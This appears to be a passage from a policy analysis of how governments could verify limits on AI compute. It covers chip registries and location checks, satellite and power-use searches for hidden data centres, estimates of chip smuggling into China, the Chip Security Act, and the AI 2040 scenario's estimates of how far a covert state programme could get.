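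They also propose that the United States could ask a foreign owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. An owner who had moved the chip to a forbidden country would struggle to meet the deadline. Honest owners could comply easily, because data centres replace failed chips anyway. This may suit an exporter and its customers, but the Chinese army seems very unlikely to send its chips to an American embassy.

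Inspectors can look for undeclared chips inside a declared site by measuring its electricity use. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so a data centre with 50,000 of them should use about 65 megawatts (MW). If the meter shows 100 MW, the extra 35 MW could power another 27,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that this comparison becomes difficult when a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI with other computing, because its expected power use is then uncertain.

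### Checking locations over the internet

A verifier could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China. Using several servers would narrow the area further, but the method is too imprecise to identify a building.

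The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

The delay gives only an upper limit on distance, and that limit can be wrong. An owner with an unusually fast connection could make a chip seem nearer than it is, and anyone who controlled the timing servers could falsify the results. The most serious weakness is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined state. They mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in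 2020. Replacing insecure chips would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a small, secure processor to each existing chip, instead of using new chips, and sealing both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. They estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Inspectors would need physical access to each chip at least once, so they would have to find it first.

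Even a perfectly secure system of this kind would not locate a hidden cluster. Chips reply only when they are switched on and connected, and the owner of a secret site can keep them off the internet. A missing reply is evidence only if the verifier already has that chip on a list and expects a reply. Location checks therefore require an existing registry, though they can make it cheaper to maintain.

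American lawmakers have considered making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced AI chips. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so Beijing would learn nothing from it about American data centres. A treaty between the two countries would need a way to verify the location of chips in both.

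### Searching for undeclared sites

If a state holds chips that it has never declared, other governments have to look for the sites that house them. Satellites are the obvious tool, and what gives a data centre away is mainly its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue fades as sites get smaller:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into a building of 2,000 square metres, but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the combination stands out.
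- At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

An automated classifier by Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, fits this pattern. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis. Better methods might find smaller sites.

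Infrared images can show whether a building stays at nearly the same temperature day and night, as a data centre does when its chips run constantly. Neither infrared images nor ordinary photographs are likely to reveal whether the computers inside contain AI chips. Aircraft and drones can capture more detail than satellites, but still only of the building's exterior, and the state that owns the site can keep them out of its airspace.

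Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because it uses a large and steady amount of power while most commercial buildings use less at night. However, many sites use 10 MW or more. Estimates of the number of data centres above that size worldwide run from 335 to 1,325, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. A foreign government would need the local utility's help, or a spy in its offices, to see the records. The records would also leave out a site that generates its own power.

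Investigators can also trace payments for chips, cooling equipment and other data centre parts, though a small site leaves few records. Intercepted communications are of limited help because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even at an underground site, but only if investigators already suspect the site and place sensors nearby.

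Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody had tried to hide them, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state had tried. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly says that large clusters would probably be known and monitored, and that a cheat would be more likely to use small secret data centres.

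Inspecting every possible site would take too long. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. If a tenth of these were in one country, inspectors would have 1,000 to 3,000 candidates there, not counting other kinds of building. At the 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's draft, visiting them all would take 50 to 150 years. Inspectors would begin with the most suspicious sites, so their success would depend on the intelligence they received.

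### How much power a hidden programme would need

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. They also cite an estimate that the computing power of AI chips per watt grows 1.6-fold a year. A hidden programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need

500,000 × 1.3 kW = 650 MW

if it used H100s, and

650 MW ÷ 1.6^4 ≈ 100 MW

if it used chips four years more advanced. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kilowatt per H100, which lowers the two results to 500 MW and 76 MW.

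At 650 MW, the programme would use as much electricity as about 550,000 American homes. It would be difficult to take that much from a public grid unnoticed, so a state might want its own supply. Scher and Thiergart compare such needs with the output of the reactors on American warships. There are at least 100 of these reactors, and each produces from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. The older chips would need several of the largest reactors, while the newer chips might need only one. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a network of sites, though not easily.

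The comparison with naval reactors shows that compact generators of this size exist, but not that a state could spare one or build another without rivals noticing. Heat is also a problem, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a reactor typically releases about 2 MW of waste heat for every 1 MW of electricity it produces. A 650 MW programme with its own reactors would have to get rid of nearly 2,000 MW of heat, and infrared satellites look for such heat. A 100 MW programme would have to get rid of about 300 MW, which it could divide among several sites.

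Splitting the chips among many sites makes each site much less visible. A hundred sites with 5,000 H100s each would draw 6.5 MW per site, which is below the level at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. With chips four years newer, each site would draw 1 MW for the same computing. More efficient chips also increase the amount of computing that can go undetected by satellites. On Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption, 10 MW powers 10,000 H100-equivalents today, but would power about 65,000 after four years of such gains.

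These gains come only with new chips. If an agreement cut off a hidden programme's supply on the day it took effect, the programme would keep its old chips and their power needs. The fall from 650 MW to 100 MW would help a state that waited to build its secret stock, or one that kept obtaining chips despite the agreement. Tracking new chips therefore also preserves the small chance of finding old ones by their power use. An agreement signed four years later would have to contend with the lower figure from the start.

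### Why the main studies follow chips

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than buildings, mainly because they expect developers to be able to train a model across many sites. Their example is 100,000 chips divided among 20 data centres, and they think a state would gladly accept a 30% cost increase to avoid detection. Rahman found a much higher penalty for the largest runs, but that was for sites of 16 chips rather than the 5,000 in their example. Harack and colleagues go further than Scher and Thiergart, making the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training in one place. On that assumption, an agreement has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

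Data centres are also a poor proxy for what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, more than 80% of their electricity went to work other than AI. Some run classified government networks, and a state would resist opening these to foreign inspectors, even just to confirm that they contained no AI chips. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that electricity has so many uses that accounting for all of it would be more intrusive than accounting for chips. By contrast, all advanced AI chips pass through a handful of factories.

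Scher and Thiergart still see some value in searching for buildings, which they think might work if the agreement only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. They would use both approaches but rely mainly on counting chips.

The case for tracking chips is strong for those not yet made, but much weaker for the millions that already exist, because nobody has tracked them from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But any chips that search missed could remain usable for years. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators had to replace only about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a hidden stock would lose less than 5% of its chips in a decade, though failures may become more common as chips age.

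Governments could reduce this problem by starting a chip registry before they agreed on any limits. Each year, the registry would add that year's production to the chips inspectors could track, so untracked chips would become a smaller share of the total. Scher and Thiergart include tracking existing chips among the measures that need to start early.

Inspectors who rely only on what states declare can miss secret programmes. The IAEA once concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites, and the inspectors did not know where else to look. The IAEA then began to assess each state as a whole, using a much broader range of information.

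### Which tools are ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce each tool. They assumed a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had little confidence in most of their estimates. The table compares some of these estimates with the situation in 2026.

| Tool | Time needed, as estimated in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
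|---|---|---|
| Inspection of chip factories | Under 1 year | Proposed; American rules require some customer reports from chipmakers |
| Registry of chips and locations | Under 1 year | Proposed; some foreign data centres keep logs for the United States |
| Chip counts at declared sites | Under 1 year | In use for export controls |
| Jointly monitored gates | Under 2 years | Proposed for AI, with a precedent in nuclear arms control |
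| Location checks by reply time | 2 to 4 years | Prototype built; Nvidia developing a version |
| Sealed case with a secure processor | 2 to 5 years | Proposed |
| Satellite search, visible and infrared | Under 1 year | In use; visible images tested on a few small sites |
| Spies and financial intelligence | Under 1 year | In use for other purposes; effectiveness for AI unclear |

The estimates leave out how well a tool would work, and a method that can start quickly is of little use if a state can easily defeat it. They also assume money and staff that enforcement agencies lack. Avellar and Grunewald say the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald consider this insufficient. They propose giving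 much of the work to exporters and private auditors, but no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Rival governments would be unlikely to trust auditors accredited by one side.

All the tools in the table concern where chips are. Harack and colleagues think governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, though five years of serious effort might make it possible. Governments could cap the number of chips without waiting for that ability.

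Until governments agree to inspections, they have to rely on their own intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues expect unilateral methods to reveal roughly how much another state is investing in computing and power, but little about the work itself. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests. Outsiders cannot test this, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence is.

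One party's intelligence can be hard for the others to verify. A government that discovered a secret data centre might be unable to prove that it exists without exposing a source. A challenge inspection could supply the proof, but the United States or China could veto the inspection under MIRI's draft agreement.

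## Chip smuggling to China and the error in a compute count

No country has yet accepted a ceiling on its compute, but the United States has tried to impose one on China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and it tightened the rules a year later. These export controls are the closest real test of a compute ceiling but, unlike a party to a treaty, China never agreed to them and has not opened its data centres to a count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling the restricted chips is not illegal inside China. The controls therefore test how well outsiders can limit and count a rival's chips without the rival's help.

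Washington has also kept changing which chips Chinese companies can buy. Until April 2025, they could buy the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, and they imported the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the much stronger H200. By 11 May, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds it unclear whether Washington wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or only influence how it develops.

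### From traced cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure in two ways, one starting from chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains and the other from sales on the Chinese grey market.

The supply-chain estimate is based on twelve alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. In one of the smaller cases, Florida prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake property company to get 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). The A100 is an older chip, so Epoch AI counts these as only 126 H100-equivalents.

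Two cases make up almost 90% of the traced compute. The larger, the alleged Super Micro scheme, involves 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors say a front company bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent most of them on to China. The other case involves 111,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Most of the allegations are still unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

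Epoch AI therefore discounts the traced total. It assumes that at least half of the Super Micro servers got through, that anywhere between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did, and that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate. Taking the middle of each range leaves roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then scales up for smuggling that nobody noticed:

total smuggled = discounted traced compute ÷ detection rate.

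The detection rate is the share of smuggled compute that journalists or investigators have found. Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain inputs, but simple division shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. The last column assumes that China had another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, as Epoch AI's figures imply.

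| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undetected (H100e) | Smuggled share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.35 million | 56% |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 | 33% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 | 20% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 | 14% |

The full simulation of the supply-chain cases gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the assumed detection rate reproduces nearly all of that range, so that assumption matters most.

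Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, and a note gives 10% to 60%. Epoch AI expects investigators to detect more chip smuggling than some other illegal trade, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. That is plausible, but a single rate has to cover both very large schemes and small dealers. At 25%, the undetected compute would equal about five more schemes of Super Micro's size, after the same discounts. It is hard to say whether that many large schemes could have escaped notice, though thousands of small sales could have done so more easily.

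The grey-market estimate avoids this problem but has others. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers, in line with the 70 to 100 that newspaper investigations found, and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers smuggled in without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

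Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the supply-chain cases. This narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods make independent errors. However, they share some evidence, since several of the same dealers appear in both. The lower end of the combined range, 290,000, is also close to the undiscounted total of the traced cases. Epoch AI says the true figure is almost certainly above 300,000, but that minimum would seem much less certain if the Megaspeed allegation proved false.

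### Other estimates and records

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated the smuggling for 2024 alone in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The model simulates smuggling through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and through cloud companies that buy in bulk and send on part of the stock. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

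CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is close to the model's median, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. It also cites an estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk of 452,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2025, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates agree fairly well but are far from independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its grey-market model from CNAS. The main difference is that Epoch AI assumes more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

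Official records give much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also found $13.4 million of restricted chips in 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price the universities paid, these shipments would contain about 450 chips. Together, the two sets of records would then account for roughly one in every thousand chips in Epoch AI's central estimate.

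C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Such records are good evidence that restricted chips reach particular buyers, including institutions with ties to the Chinese military, but they are almost useless for estimating a national total.

### How much the ceiling restricted China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. Including legal imports and domestic chips, China would have had 8% or 9% of the world total. Export controls probably explain part of this low share, but China itself also restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed them again in July 2025.

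Smuggled chips are also expensive. Epoch AI notes that they can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would cut the number a company could buy on a fixed budget by a third to a half. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and found that export controls caused shortages and friction but did not stop the military from getting advanced American chips. Controls that are partly evaded can therefore slow a programme without holding it to any particular number of chips.

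### How large a breach could hide in the count

Suppose that at the end of 2025 a treaty had frozen China's stock at 1.86 million H100-equivalents, the total that Epoch AI's median implies. If smuggling was really at the top of the range, China would have been 940,000 over the limit, and outsiders relying on this evidence could not have detected the excess. If one programme controlled even a tenth of that excess, its 94,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% of their top speed, over a thousand times the cap on training in MIRI's draft treaty.

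To use smuggled chips in a covert programme, a state would have to gather them from the many companies and institutions that own them. Some grey-market orders are for only 200 or 300 chips. The error in the national count is therefore an upper limit on how much a covert programme could take from the smuggled stock, and the practical figure is probably well below it.

The error can also make an honest party look guilty. If the true figure was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, China would have had 370,000 fewer H100-equivalents than the median implies. An accusation based on the median could then be false, and China could refute it only by opening its data centres to inspection.

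A count of chips inside China also misses compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI leaves out this compute because American rules generally allowed companies to rent it. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Anyone setting a national ceiling would need to decide whether rented chips count towards the limit of the country that houses them or the country whose companies use them.

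### Measures that would narrow the range

In each of the two largest alleged smuggling cases, a single company bought tens of thousands of chips. Regular checks on a few dozen large importers could therefore cover most of the trade that investigators have traced, though they would be less effective against small dealers.

Location checks over the internet could show which importers to visit. Tang and Tran report that specialists see them mainly as a way to flag chips that deserve attention, such as those that stop responding or appear in an unexpected country. The checks have limited precision, so it can be unclear which country a chip near a border is in.

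Few AI chips have location checks so far. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to provide location data for American government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the company's tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers just over 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips of all makes that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Before the announcement, most customers could choose whether to take part, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that did.

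A tracker packed with a shipment can show that the shipment has left its declared route. But it follows the packaging or the server, so it provides little information about the chips once someone unpacks them. Such trackers would help investigators find smuggling routes more than they would help anyone count a country's stock of chips.

More inspectors would help if they returned to the same sites. One order for 2,400 H100s was large enough that Nvidia inspected the site, yet Epoch AI still lists the order among its smuggling cases. Repeat visits need money, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had $55 million a year for enforcement, while CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals. CNAS proposes that exporters notify the bureau of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would give inspectors a list to check against.

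Some of these inspections would have to be random to improve the estimate itself. Investigators normally follow tips, so the cases they find are a poor guide to how many they miss. If they audited a random sample of foreign buyers and found 5% of the chips missing, they could estimate the missing share for all buyers without using a detection rate from tax evasion.

Rewards for informants might expose schemes that leave few records. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill then went to the House of Representatives.

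Like other kinds of chip tracking, these measures would do little about chips already smuggled into China, which may total more than a million H100-equivalents.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip tracking is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. Its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for every advanced AI chip exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism could be a location check, an inspection at the buyer's site or a periodic statement by a reliable company that it still has all its chips.

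That choice would largely determine how much the law improved the count. With a location check or an inspection, the government has its own evidence and doesn't have to rely on a company's statement. The text would also let the department record the location and current user of each exported chip, which would be the closest thing yet to a registry. It does not direct the department to require a remote off switch or physical changes to the hardware, and the department could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

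The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version of the bill would create work for about ten more full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people could process reports and licences but would be too few to regularly inspect data centres around the world.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Democratic congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's later decision to require location data from some customers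 makes Foster's account easier to believe.

As of early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval it needed to enter the final defence package, along with two other bills. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had made few changes. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline in the June text survives, the tracking rules would be due around the end of 2027.

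The two companion bills would further limit the compute China can obtain instead of making the count of it more accurate. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking equipment by companies in allied countries. Beijing has repeatedly denounced all three bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

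### Whether an agreed regime would count better

Supporters of a treaty can reply that the smuggling estimates are so uncertain because no inspectors have access to factories and data centres. Epoch AI needs a detection rate only because it cannot do the bookkeeping that such inspectors could. A treaty would also require China to forbid its companies to hold undeclared chips, which would make the open grey market illegal. Tang and Tran warn that closer monitoring of American chips may push China towards its own, which no American tracker covers. Access to Chinese factories would then become more important over time.

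The argument is sound but has little direct evidence behind it, because no government has tried such a regime for AI chips. The Megaspeed case is the closest to a trial. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia, which had access to its sites, catalogued equipment there equivalent to only about 86,000. Comparing import records with site visits thus showed a gap of about 50,000 chips at a named company, without any need to guess a detection rate.

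They did not explain the gap. Some of the equipment may have been in storage or not yet installed when Nvidia counted it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said his company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". American officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Two years of investigation have not publicly settled what happened to one company's chips, so inspectors could expect similar disputes across a whole country.

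A government's secret stock of chips would also be harder to detect than a smuggler's. Smugglers have to advertise to find customers, so journalists can call them. A government could order its own companies to hand over chips and say nothing.

An agreed count would still have to begin with the chips already in China, including smuggled ones that their owners might be reluctant to declare. If inspectors accounted for 95% of a stock of 1.86 million H100-equivalents, about 93,000 would remain missing. That is about a tenth of the 940,000 that could go unnoticed today, but still more than the roughly 75,000 H100s in the largest hidden training network that Rahman simulated.

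## How far a hidden programme could get: the estimates in AI 2040

Governments could accept an imperfect chip count if a hidden programme could do little with the chips that inspectors missed. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, estimates how much such a programme could do. In it, the United States and China agree on a deal called Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

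Under Plan A, both countries move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, describes what follows in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments raise a shared ceiling on capabilities until the mid-2030s, stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and spend years using that AI to make superintelligence safe. They have to finish before a cheat with hidden chips could build superintelligence alone. The forecasters modelled such a cheat in a supplement on covert projects and defended the main steps in replies to readers after the launch.

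### How many chips a state could hide

The forecasters assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the Chinese effort and the American search are competent. They estimate with 80% confidence that China could then keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

Other figures from the scenario and its readers roughly agree with this interval when put on the same scale. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 (0.1%) to 2.8 million (1.4%). The forecasters' median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of the total, the middle of the interval. In the branch of the scenario about a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000, or 0.25%. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of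 existing chips, which would leave 3 million, slightly above the top of the interval.

One of the forecasters said that the 1.5 million was "before accounting for detection". A reader found this hard to reconcile with the interval, which already assumes that the United States has no unambiguous evidence. Both statements can be true if the interval concerns only what the United States knows when the deal begins and "detection" means later discovery. On that reading, a programme would start with a stock of 1.5 million but might later lose it.

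A given share of the world's chips is also a much larger share of China's. On Epoch AI's figures, China had 8% or 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If it still had 9% when the deal began, hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding about 16% of its own. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. In that case, China could hide at most about 0.14% of the world's compute, which is close to the bottom of the forecasters' interval.

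Smuggling estimates provide a rough check on the forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's compute, twice the top of the forecasters' interval, but it would be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million H100-equivalents. The forecasters' low percentages therefore depend on most of the world's chips in 2029 being new, and on governments tracking new chips much better than they do now. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a thorough search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is 5% of the present stock.

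### From a share of the chips to more than a decade

A reader who worked through the branch inferred that the hidden programme would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader also noted that the deal takes full effect in early 2030, and that superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the scenario's unrestrained race. This raises the question of why a hidden programme would need more than ten years to make the progress that an unrestrained race would make in about one.

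One of the forecasters replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the programme would have very little of it. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so a programme with 500,000 would have about 0.5% of the world's research compute.

The forecasters' best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute causes a sixfold slowdown makes it possible to check this roughly. If s is the slowdown for each tenfold cut, R is the leading developer's research compute divided by the hidden programme's, and T is the time the leader would need, then the hidden programme needs

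T × s^(log₁₀ R).

Several developers share the world's research compute, so suppose the leading one has a fifth of it, or 20 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how long a hidden programme would take to do one year of the leader's work, for the best guess and both ends of the forecasters' 80% interval.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of world's compute | s = 3.5 | s = 6 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
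| 200,000 | 0.1% | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 7 years | 18 years | 28 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 4 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |

With 500,000 chips, the best guess gives 18 years, which supports the claim of more than a decade. With the median stock of 1.5 million chips, it gives seven and a half years. The programme would then need more than a decade only if the leader still had at least sixteen months of work left when the deal began. Astral Codex Ten gives its figure of "somewhere north of a decade" for a hidden share of 1.5%, six times what the branch assumes. With that stock, the programme would need more than a decade only if the leader were more than two years from superintelligence.

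The timing of the deal therefore matters about as much as the number of hidden chips. One forecaster thinks the outlook is very good if the deal begins a year before AI can fully automate coding, as in the scenario, and better still if it begins earlier. Covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when AI already does much of the research.

This calculation is cruder than the forecasters' own model. It extrapolates from a guess about one tenfold cut to a larger gap, and it assumes the hidden programme starts level with the leader and gets no outside help. If researchers can easily replace compute, which nobody has established, the programme would progress faster than the table indicates.

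The amount of computing needed is a smaller obstacle. In a discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader recalled that in the forecasters' earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional company uses 4 × 10^28 FLOP to create its superintelligent system. If chips run at 30% of their top speed, as the reader assumes, 500,000 H100s would need eight and a half years to do this, and 1.5 million would need less than three. The FLOP figure comes from a story, but it suggests that a programme with several years available could complete the training if it knew what to train.

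### Chip wear and later discoveries

A ten-year programme needs chips that last. One reader claimed that AI chips mostly break after about five years, and did not remember the supplement addressing this. If a fifth of the surviving chips failed every year, only 11% would still work after ten years, and the programme's total compute over that time would equal what its full original stock could provide in four and a half years. At the much lower replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the programme would lose almost no compute.

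That rate comes from a single study, and the five-year claim has no source. A hidden programme would run its chips hard and could not return faulty ones to the manufacturer, so its losses would probably fall between the two. Negotiators would be unwise to rely on chip wear to end such a programme.

Replacement chips are a bigger concern, because of how much compute Plan A would add. Forethought's Tom Davidson notes that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 in the scenario. A starting stock of 200 million H100-equivalents would become 20 billion. If 0.01% of the new chips went missing, the hidden programme would gain 2 million H100-equivalents, four times the stock it has in the branch. The parties to the deal would therefore need to track new chips far more accurately than old ones. Joint control of the factories makes this possible in principle, but no government has tracked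 any large stock of chips to within 0.01%.

The forecasters also expect later discoveries to expose a covert programme. One of them wrote that by 2040 both sides would be very confident that no such programme existed, thanks to reliable lie detectors and ways of verifying AI work without revealing its contents. He was less sure that inspectors would find a programme of that size without these tools, but still thought it very likely. After all, a site with 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts.

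In the scenario, lie detectors arrive in 2037. That would be in time to stop a programme that needs 18 years, but a programme with 1.5 million chips could be finishing that same year. One of the forecasters put the chance of such a technology at about two in three if AI stops at the level of top human experts, and said elsewhere that Plan A does not depend on it.

Conventional spying also has less time to uncover a fast programme. A reader who was less afraid of covert projects thought espionage had a more than 70% chance of uncovering one. If that meant 70% over ten years at a constant yearly rate, the chance of discovery within five years would be 45%.

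### What a hidden programme could learn from outside

A covert programme would also benefit from other people's research. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough guesses of the fraction of algorithmic progress that would leak to covert programmes under three regimes. Under total research transparency, developers publish nearly all their research, and 67% would leak. Under filtered transparency, researchers work in a guarded area that also houses the chips, but they can go home and edited reports can leave. In that case 47% would leak, mainly in researchers' memories. Under algorithmic security, nobody inside may leave or communicate with the outside world, and 14% would leak.

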